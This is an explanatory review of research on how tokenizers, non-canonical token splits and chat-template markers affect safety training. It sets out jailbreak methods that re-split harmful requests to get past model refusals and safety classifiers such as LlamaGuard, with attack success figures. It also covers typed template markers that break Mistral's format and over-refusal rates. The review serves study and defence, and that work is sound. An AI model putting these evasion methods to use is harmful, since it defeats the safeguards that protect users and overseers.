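# How tokenizers and delimiters affect the generalization of safety training in language models

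## What do tokenizers, chat templates and safety training do?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, each represented by a number. Chat products place the user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's replies. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples with ordinary spelling, the usual division into tokens and the model's own template. Someone can misspell a request, divide it into different tokens, add a stray bracket or break the template without changing the request's meaning. Researchers have found that models sometimes still refuse harmful requests after such changes and sometimes do not, and they disagree about why.

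### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, and its vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, then stays fixed. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems. At the time, these systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had trouble with any word outside them.

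BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and stores the join as a merge rule. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in most current models, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In plain English text, each letter is one byte, so the difference rarely matters there.

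Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example whose sample contains the four words low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of each word. The first four merge rules produce the tokens r·, lo, low and er·, each of which occurs in two of the words. The word "lower" is not in the sample, but the rules still apply to it and split it into low and er·.

| Merge rule | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
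| (start) | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| join r and · | l, o, w, e, r· |
| join l and o | lo, w, e, r· |
| join lo and w | low, e, r· |
| join e and r· | low, er· |

No further rule fits, so the tokenizer returns two tokens, low and er·. The vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, so lo, w, er· and low, e, r· also spell the same word. The tokenizer never produces either sequence, because it always applies the rules in the same order until none fits. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "penguin" into p and enguin, although peng and uin are also in its vocabulary.

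### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

A tokenizer has an encoding function, τ, which turns a string into a sequence of tokens, and a decoding function, κ, which joins a sequence of tokens back into a string. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, state the condition that κ(τ(x)) = x for every string x, meaning that encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text.

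Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result does not always return the original sequence. For example, lo, w, er· decodes to "lower", but "lower" encodes to low, er·. The sequence τ(x) that the tokenizer produces is the canonical tokenization of x. Every other sequence v for which κ(v) = x is a non-canonical tokenization.

A string can be segmented into tokens in many ways. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and a segmentation either cuts at a gap or does not. If every substring were in the vocabulary, every pattern of cuts would be valid, and there would be 2^(n−1) segmentations. *PBoS* (2020), a paper on building word representations from subwords, states this result as a proposition. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the example of the string "aaa" with the vocabulary a, aa and aaa, which has four segmentations: aaa; a, aa; aa, a; and a, a, a.

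Real vocabularies contain only some substrings, so the true number is lower. In the toy vocabulary above, "low" and "er·" have three segmentations each, and no token crosses from one to the other, so the whole word has nine segmentations instead of the 32 the formula gives. The number still grows exponentially with the length of the text, because the choices in one word multiply with those in the next. Ten words with nine segmentations each have about 3.5 billion combined. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. It also shows that a model usually, but not always, gives the canonical tokenization the highest probability. For the word "tongueless", Google's Gemma gives a probability of 0.518 to the split into "tongue" and "less", and 0.474 to the canonical split,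 in which one token straddles the two parts.

### Changing the split and changing the string

An experimenter can give a model an unusual token sequence either by splitting the same string differently or by editing the string, which also changes the tokens the tokenizer produces.

If someone types "lowwer", the four toy merge rules produce three tokens (low, w, er·) instead of the two they produce for "lower". The misspelling fragments the word, but low, w, er· is still the canonical tokenization of what the person typed. The sequence lo, w, er· also has three tokens, but it is a non-canonical tokenization of the correctly spelled "lower".

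If a model responds differently to lo, w, er· than to low, er·, the segmentation must be the cause, since nothing else has changed. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) relies on this by comparing only sequences that decode to the same string. A different response to the misspelling "lowwer" could come from the extra tokens or from the extra letter, which would change the input even for a model that read single characters. An experiment with misspellings needs a further control to separate these causes.

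Even an edit that readers can't see, such as a space at the end of a prompt, can change a model's output. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, an older model, the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave the next word, "one", a probability of 0.98 and continued with the one-eyed man who is king. When a space was added to the end of the prompt, that probability fell to 0.0000005, and the model continued with "ills of the world". GPT-2 has a token for "one" with a space in front of it. A space at the end of the prompt becomes its own token, so the model then needs a different token for "one", which seldom follows a lone space in its training text. The effect arises through the tokenizer, but this is an edit rather than a re-segmentation because the string changed.

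The two methods also need different kinds of access. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that tokenization runs on the server. A person typing into a hosted chat product therefore controls only the characters. Supplying a non-canonical tokenization requires running the model oneself or using a service that accepts token IDs directly.

### The chat template

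A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long sequence of tokens and continues it, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains. The template marks where each message begins and ends and who sent it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the template for Llama 3. When a user sends one short sentence asking for the capital of France, the model receives the following:

| Part of the sequence | Kind |
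|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | special token |
| Marker that opens a role label | special token |
| The word "user" | ordinary text |
| Marker that closes the role label | special token |
| Line breaks | ordinary characters |
| What is France's capital? | the user's message |
| Marker for the end of the turn | special token |
| A second role label, with the word "assistant", and line breaks | special tokens around ordinary text |

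The sequence ends with the label that opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Hugging Face warns that without this label, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

All the markers and line breaks in the table are delimiters, which show where a piece of text begins or ends. The line breaks are ordinary characters that could occur in any document. The special tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), carry structural meaning instead of linguistic content.

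Developers have not always kept the markers that structure a conversation separate from ordinary text. Mistral AI at first marked the user's turn with `[INST]` and encoded this marker like any other text. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the tokenizer might then split it into three tokens, and a user could break the template by typing the same characters into a message. Later versions use a reserved token number that no typed string can produce. Other models separate markers from text less strictly. Zhan and colleagues found that the twelve-character marker that opens a turn in Alibaba's Qwen3 can reach the model as either one special token or six ordinary ones, depending on how the server has set up the tokenizer.

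Templates also differ from model to model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists DeepSeek-7B-Chat's template as just the words "User" and "Assistant" followed by colons. Hugging Face shows two chat models built from the same Mistral model that use different templates, and says either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular disposition to answer questions or decline them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example conversations in the chat template, and it learns to produce the replies in them. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better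 reply more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families include a separate model for each stage, which allowed Zheng and colleagues to test when in training a given behaviour appears.

Models usually learn to refuse during fine-tuning and preference training. In fine-tuning, developers add examples of harmful requests answered with refusals. For preference training, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used 10,000 pairs of replies to harmful requests, in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. It added 10,000 pairs for harmless requests. In one version of this second set, a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, to discourage the model from refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). *QA-LIGN* (2025) obtained its pairs by sending the same prompts to a safety-trained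 model and to a version of it without safeguards.

Over-refusal is a persistent side effect of safety training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on adversarial prompts refused 32 to 36% of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled attacks lowered the rate to 14 to 17%. But it also raised the attack success rate on one test, from 2.1% to 5.1% when training prompts were chosen for difficulty and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random.

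Safety data is a small share of what a model learns from. The fine-tuning collection for Tülu 3 has more than 939,000 examples, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) drew a safety subset of just over 100,000 from it. Research models often get far less. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which also teaches safety at an earlier stage, built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, half of them about safety, and held out 1,000 for validation. *QA-LIGN* trained on 1,600 plainly worded harmful prompts.

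*AprielGuard* (2025) describes public safety collections that mix direct requests with adversarial ones, including WildJailbreak, which has more than 262,000 prompts with responses. But the tokenizer still splits adversarial wording in the normal way. Steger and colleagues note that standard training exposes a model only to these canonical tokenizations, and in *Adversarial Tokenization* Geh and colleagues observe that none of the common safety methods accounts for other tokenizations. They found that splitting a harmful request differently can get it answered. One candidate remedy is stochastic tokenization, which means training on randomly chosen segmentations. Pretraining text also includes typing errors and all kinds of odd formatting, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, which researchers call mismatched generalization.

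### How researchers measure refusal

The simplest test of whether an attack succeeded searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, acknowledges that this test needs few resources and is reproducible, but considers it a weak proxy for compliance. The test works at all because refusals in safety data have to be direct and unambiguous, so their wording varies little.

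A response can lack every phrase on the list and still contain nothing harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's refusals) on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge that examined the content of the same responses gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

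Incoherent answers cause the same error. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable. This is a particular risk in studies of altered text, because a prompt garbled enough to prevent a refusal may also prevent a useful answer.

Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. The StrongREJECT judge reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

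score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other qualities, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A reply with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for conviction scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75.

Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT judge against human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overstated harmfulness by 0.012 on average, while phrase matching overstated it by 0.484. Mu later compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses. JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores each, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench, a classifier trained for the purpose, 88.3%. On a harder set that left out explicit refusals, human labelers marked as failures about a third of the responses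 that the weakest judge counted as successful attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts at least one response as a success, so it depends on how many responses the researchers collect for each request. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests without a jailbreak, 100 times each. Phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, and the judge that followed the StrongREJECT criteria did so for half of them.

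## Can a model understand text split in ways it never saw?

Splitting a harmful request in an unusual way is a safety problem only if the model still understands the request, because otherwise it can't answer it, however poorly its safety training covers such input. Tests on ordinary questions show that some models keep most of their understanding, but how much they keep depends on the model, the language and how finely the text is split.

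### Test scores under unfamiliar splits

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to answer requests, on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. They kept the wording of every question and changed only its tokens. For random tokenization, they divided the canonical tokens into smaller valid ones, with every finer split equally likely. For character-level tokenization, they made each character its own token. The models had no extra training for either method.

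The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On some tests, character-level tokens lower one model's score much more than another's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's score fell from 87.3% to 78.8% and OLMo's from 73.9% to 38.1%.

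These percentages make weak results look better than they are, because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. With character-level tokens, OLMo fell from 58.6% to 51.6% on Winogrande, where each question has two options. It kept 88% of its original score, but 51.6% is only 1.6 points above what guessing would get.

The model with the best normal scores also kept the largest share of them, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models are weak evidence for this, since they also differ in their tokenizers and training data. Comparisons within one model family are more convincing. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave character-level tokens to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. On an easy science test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 24.5 percentage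 points, the 3-billion model lost 6.7, and the 7-billion model lost 2.3. But size alone is not enough, since a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral lost 58.4 points on the same test.

Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips each merge rule with a chosen probability, to produce tokenizations of many different lengths. Average scores fell as the number of tokens rose relative to the canonical tokenization.

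### Tasks that improve

An unfamiliar tokenization helps on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected the normal tokenization to hurt performance, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on all four when they split the text differently.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit a set of initials | 49.7% | 57.4% |
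| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For the first three tasks, the researchers used character-level tokenization as the alternative, which gives the model more direct access to spelling. For arithmetic, they changed only how digits were grouped. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000, 000, so the groups always line up with thousands and millions. Because the researchers chose these tasks to favour the alternative tokenization, the gains are weak evidence of how it would affect typical requests. But they show that a model can use information in a token sequence unlike those in its training.

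### Why fine-tuning matters

Base models, which have only had pretraining, respond very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them character-level prompts, at most 32% of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One base model, asked for a recipe to serve to guests, began "I aam glade tio hear". The garbled text went on to mention guests and the home, so the model had understood at least part of the question.

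To separate understanding from writing, the researchers asked a base and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model to repeat single words split into unusual tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model two versions of a word, one misspelt and one spelt correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelt. The models scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

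Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model recognize the words but take the unusual tokens for spelling mistakes. A base model continues a document in its existing style, so it follows apparent mistakes with more mistakes. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose whatever the user's message looks like. The misspelling test is the weaker part of this argument, since a model that could not follow the question would also score about 50%. The base models' output is better evidence because it contains the kind of errors that imitation would produce.

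In the model families with a separate model for each training stage, most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. To find out which part of fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on instructions and responses, and then repeated the training with one change at a time. They measured the share of common words in its answers to character-level prompts:

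- Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 0.786.
- The ability survived when the model also learned to predict the instructions, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the chat template.
- Without any labels between instruction and response, the score fell to 0.070.
- When the researchers kept the template but filled it with single responses cut in two, so that the "user" wrote the first part and the "assistant" the rest, the score was 0.181.

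A model therefore needs both to learn from real exchanges between two parties and to see a marker between turns, as neither was enough on its own.

Geh and colleagues' attacks show that refusal does not always carry over to unusual splits the way fluent answering does, even though models also learn to refuse largely at this stage.

### How a model rebuilds words from pieces

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. Because information only moves forward, the model can't combine all the pieces of a split word until the last one.

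Researchers call this combining of tokens "detokenization". According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 can recover a whole word from unfamiliar pieces. They split words that normally form one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary had the vector closest to that of the last piece. By layer 15 of 32, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. The model recovered misspelt words less often, about 40% of the time.

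Another experiment tested whether the model uses the rebuilt word. Llama 2 named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was one token and 88% when it was split in two. Deleting the feedforward outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it only to 74%, so the model was evidently relying on the rebuilt name to answer.

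Yang and colleagues found a similar process with character-level tokens, where the model also has to find the word's boundaries. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any position in the text. At the best layer, three models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens. Removing the recovered words from the early layers lowered the models' test scores substantially, while removing them only from later layers made little difference. Recovery fell when they blocked attention between the characters of the same word in the first five layers.

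But recovery does not explain the differences between models very well. On the easy science test, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered up to 70% and lost 35.8. The timing may matter more than the total, since Llama recovered most of its words late, when removing them no longer affected its answers. Qwen may also represent words in a form that the measure misses.

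*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies which attention heads help Llama 2 rebuild a word from its pieces, which Yang and colleagues did not do. Heads are the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Busigin and Pinter paired splits that end in the same piece, where the model rebuilds one word but not the other. For example, it rebuilds "poor" from po and or, but not "error" from err and or. They then copied the output of the second layer's attention from the successful run into the failed one. This moved the failed run 53% of the way towards representing the word from the successful run, such as "poor", and three heads together accounted for 39 of those 53 percentage points. The heads pass on information about the first piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last piece. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested.

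The two accounts differ over what the feedforward network does. Kaplan and colleagues say it retrieves the word from an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter argue against a simple lookup because the rebuilt word improved gradually as they strengthened the network's output. That test may not rule out a lookup, since strengthening a stored vector could also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues also call the lexicon "soft" and allow that several vectors combine to form a word.

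Rebuilding also fails for some words, and the failures are hard to guess from the spelling. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same next words as it did for the unsplit word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", which looks more natural to a person, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". They ranked all their split words by how closely the rebuilt version matched the whole word. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the best fifth and 24% of the time in the worst fifth.

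A model can therefore have a high average score and still fail to understand individual words. If one of those words makes a request harmful, the model might answer because it no longer recognizes the harm, but its answer would probably not address what was asked.

### Differences between languages

Most of these results are for English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extended the tests to 27 languages and six tasks. The table shows the average drop in score as a percentage of the score with canonical tokenization.

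| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the more stable languages, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian were less stable. Languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces were generally more sensitive to changes in how the text was split. One likely reason for English's stability is that tokenizers and training data contain more English than any other language, but the study did not separate the effects of vocabulary, training data and the languages themselves.

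Unusual splits usually make the input longer, which could cause errors by itself. To check this, the researchers ran a science test with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical tokenization. Scores still fell an average of 2.8 percentage points across the 24 languages they report. They fell 0.1 points in English and 7.8 in Hungarian, and rose slightly in French. Token boundaries therefore matter even at nearly equal length. However, many such splits differ from the canonical one in only a few places, so the result does not show how much of the larger losses comes from length.

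In some languages, a model can appear robust because its tokenizer leaves few other ways to split the text. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations, compared with roughly 10^60 for Gemma 3's tokenizer. On the science test in Gujarati, character-level tokens lowered Qwen3's score by 1.5 points and Gemma's by 10.4.

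The multilingual results also cast doubt on one of Zheng and colleagues' explanations. They found that models kept their scores better when writing short answers than when picking an option, and suggested that a model benefits from its own normally tokenized words as it writes. Across languages, however, the short-answer tasks were more sensitive to unusual tokenization, so any such benefit is not large enough to decide the outcome in general.

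### Errors when a model writes

A model can also fail to recognize that two token sequences in its own output spell the same word. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, put brackets around 5% of the main words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the original word. The researchers call these phantom edits and argue that the model mistakes the change of tokens for a change of word. Larger models also made phantom edits.

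The researchers sorted phantom edits into eight types. Some split a word into pieces, as when "unbelievable" became "un", "bel", "ievable". More often, the number of tokens stayed the same. In a closer study of one Gemma model, 72% of phantom edits replaced one token with another. The researchers attribute this largely to vocabularies that have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it.

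When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to 0–5% of trials, and the models more often produced a different word. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could already do the task and that the tokenizer caused the errors.

The evidence for that interpretation is limited. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word into or out of the brackets may have to switch between the tokens with and without a leading space. Many phantom edits could therefore be ordinary failures to make a replacement. Blocking the tokens would reduce these failures too, because it removes one way to copy the word. The experiment shows that equivalent tokens can complicate a simple editing task, but not that models misunderstand a request when someone else splits it differently.

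## Does splitting the same text differently change whether a model refuses?

Researchers can test whether refusal depends on the tokenizer by splitting the same harmful request into different tokens. In the small open models tested so far, unusual splits make refusal less reliable, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

### Early signs

The first evidence came from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether breaking up tokens would disable the computer-generated strings that some attacks add to harmful requests. For comparison, Jain and colleagues also applied BPE-dropout, skipping 40% of the merges, to harmful requests without the added string. The share of requests that the models answered rose from 6% to 11% for Vicuna and from 31% to 33% for Guanaco, and fell from 78%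 to 73% for Falcon. They concluded that models are poor at refusing when the usual tokenization is disrupted, but these three results support that conclusion only weakly.

*SafeDecoding* (2024) included the same defence in a larger comparison. It measured the defence's effect on plain harmful requests by searching the responses for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4 rate each response's harmfulness from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

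| Model and set of requests | Responses without a refusal phrase | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, AdvBench | 8% → 30% | 1.34 → 1.58 |
| Vicuna, HEx-PHI | 17% → 33% | 1.58 → 1.74 |
| Llama 2, AdvBench | 0% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama 2, HEx-PHI | 2% → 15% | 1.01 → 1.04 |

The effect looks much larger when measured by missing refusal phrases than by harmfulness ratings. On AdvBench, the share of Vicuna's responses without a refusal phrase rose by 22 percentage points. If all of those extra responses had gone from harmless to extremely harmful, the average rating would have risen by 0.88, but it rose by only 0.24. Many of them were probably confused, off topic or refusals worded differently. *SafeDecoding* also does not confirm that the text stayed exactly the same when it was split differently, so its results are only suggestive.

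### Measuring how unusual a split is

Geh and colleagues made the first systematic study of the question. To measure how far a tokenization is from the canonical one, they adapted edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Their version counts inserted tokens but not deleted ones, so the tokenization distance is the number of tokens in the new sequence that the canonical sequence does not have in the same place.

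The toy tokenizer from earlier, which splits "lower" into low and er·, gives these distances:

| Tokenization | Tokens inserted | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| low, er· | none | 0 |
| lo, w, er· | lo, w | 2 |
| lo, w, e, r· | lo, w, e, r· | 4 |
| l, o, w, e, r, · | all six characters | 6 |

The distance cannot exceed the number of characters in the string, because no tokenization has more tokens than that. To compare strings of different lengths, the researchers divided each distance by the largest possible distance for that string.

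Most tokenizations of a string are a middling distance from the canonical one, and the most common distance is about half the string's length. A random sample of all tokenizations would rarely include any close to the canonical one, so the researchers drew a separate random sample at each distance.

They first used this method to check how quickly a model loses the meaning of a text as its tokenization moves further from the canonical one. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eggs are in a carton of a dozen, at three levels of difficulty. For each question, they drew 128 tokenizations at each distance and recorded which of four normally tokenized answers the model gave the highest probability. They tested Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. Fifteen questions are very few, but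 Zheng and colleagues also found a gradual decline in understanding in much larger tests.

### Random splits of a harmful request

The researchers then repeated the procedure with a request for malicious software. At each distance, they drew 16 random tokenizations and collected 32 responses to each, for a total of 512. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, where a refusal scores 0.

The canonical tokenization tended to get the lowest scores, and scores rose with distance from it. No one had selected the other tokenizations for their effect, so the result suggests that a model's refusals can weaken across a wide range of unusual splits, not only a few rare ones.

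Llama 3's scores rose and then fell, while OLMo 2's mostly kept rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request and that OLMo 2 retains it better. That difference may only reflect size, since this OLMo model has seven times as many parameters. When Zheng and colleagues compared models of similar size, OLMo 2 lost more of its ability than the other two.

The main weakness of this experiment is that it tests only one request. Sampling 512 responses at each distance makes the curve for that request more precise, but it can't show whether other requests have similar curves.

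### Results when a search chooses the split

Geh and colleagues next searched automatically for tokenizations that made each model more likely to comply with harmful requests from AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). The table shows average StrongREJECT scores over 32 responses per request, first for the canonical tokenization and then for the one the search found.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
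|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

Scores rose in all nine cases. Each score is an average of graded ratings, so 0.275 does not mean that Llama 3 answered 27.5% of the requests. For a second measure, GPT-4o-mini rated each response for harm. On AdvBench, the share of responses with the highest harm rating rose from 1.06% to 23.65% for Llama 3, from 0.55% to 6.14% for Gemma 2 and from 0.29% to 10.79% for OLMo 2. By both measures, Llama 3 was the most affected and Gemma 2 the least on all three sets.

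The effect on Gemma 2 was sometimes very small. On the Malicious set, the share of its responses with the highest harm rating rose from 0.09% to 1.44%. The study can't isolate the cause of the differences between the three models, because they differ in size, tokenizer, pretraining and safety training.

The comparison also lacks results for random tokenizations, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from unusual tokens in general and how much from the search. Evidence about random splits is therefore still limited to the single request above and the mixed results from 2023 and 2024.

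The researchers compared their method with three jailbreaks that change the text. GCG adds a computer-generated string to the request, AutoDAN adds passages before and after it, and FFA places it in a fictional or professional scenario. On AdvBench, the new tokenizations alone scored much higher on Llama 3 than all three jailbreaks, whose best score was 0.073. But AutoDAN scored higher than the new tokenizations on Gemma 2, with 0.429, and so did FFA on OLMo 2, with 0.447.

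Combining the new tokenizations with AutoDAN also had opposite effects on different models. OLMo 2's score rose from 0.239 with AutoDAN alone to 0.670 with the combination. Llama 3 scored 0.099 with the combination, below its 0.275 with the new tokenizations alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included examples of known jailbreaks. The passages AutoDAN adds kept their normal tokens in the combined attack, so that training may have still worked against them even when the request was split unusually.

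In a further experiment, the researchers took a harmless user request and added an instruction to print an offensive phrase. They split only the added instruction into different tokens, and the models followed it more often than when it had its normal tokens.

### Safety classifiers

Some services also use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which use the same tokenizers as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, respectively. They reused the tokenizations the search had found for the chat models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each classifier labelled safe.

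| Classifier | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 3.27% → 16.15% | 9% → 16% | 33.33% → 55.56% |
| ShieldGemma | 53.27% → 63.27% | 79% → 86% | 80% → 86.67% |

On AdvBench, LlamaGuard missed 84 requests when the text was split differently, compared with 17 with normal tokens. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests even with normal tokens, so its results are weak evidence of how a good classifier would perform.

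LlamaGuard's results are useful for two reasons. The search did not target the classifier, so the tokenizations were not exploiting a peculiarity of one chat model. The classifier also only has to judge the request, so its errors can't come from difficulty in writing a reply.

The researchers also gave LlamaGuard 100 harmless questions to test whether unusual tokens alone make it more likely to flag a prompt. The average probability it assigned to "unsafe" was 0.02 with normal tokens and 0.03 with the new tokenizations. The three jailbreaks that change the text raised it to between 0.38 and 0.95. Apparently the wording of these jailbreaks makes LlamaGuard more likely to flag even a harmless question, but an unusual split does not. On 100 harmful questions, the new tokenizations lowered the probability from 0.91 to 0.84, a much smaller change than the AdvBench results might suggest.

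### Why refusal might weaken before understanding

These results seem contradictory at first, because a model that understands a harmful request well enough to answer it should also understand it well enough to refuse. Geh and colleagues explain this by the different scales of pretraining and safety training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text and adjusts the whole model. In the process, the model learns to connect meanings with many tokenizations, including ones it has never seen.
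2. Safety training comes later and uses much less data. It makes refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable, but only for requests with canonical tokens.
3. This change weakens as the tokens become more unusual, and it does so faster than the model's understanding.
4. Some tokenizations are therefore familiar enough for the model to understand but too unfamiliar to trigger a refusal.

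The argument would explain why Llama 3's harmfulness first rises as refusals weaken and then falls as the model stops understanding the request. It also led the researchers to suggest that developers may need to teach safety during pretraining.

The claim about pretraining has good support. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also found that models become partly insensitive to how a text is split, even though they train only on canonical tokenizations. Jain and colleagues had earlier suggested that this happens because misspellings and oddly divided words in the training data already break familiar words into unusual tokens.

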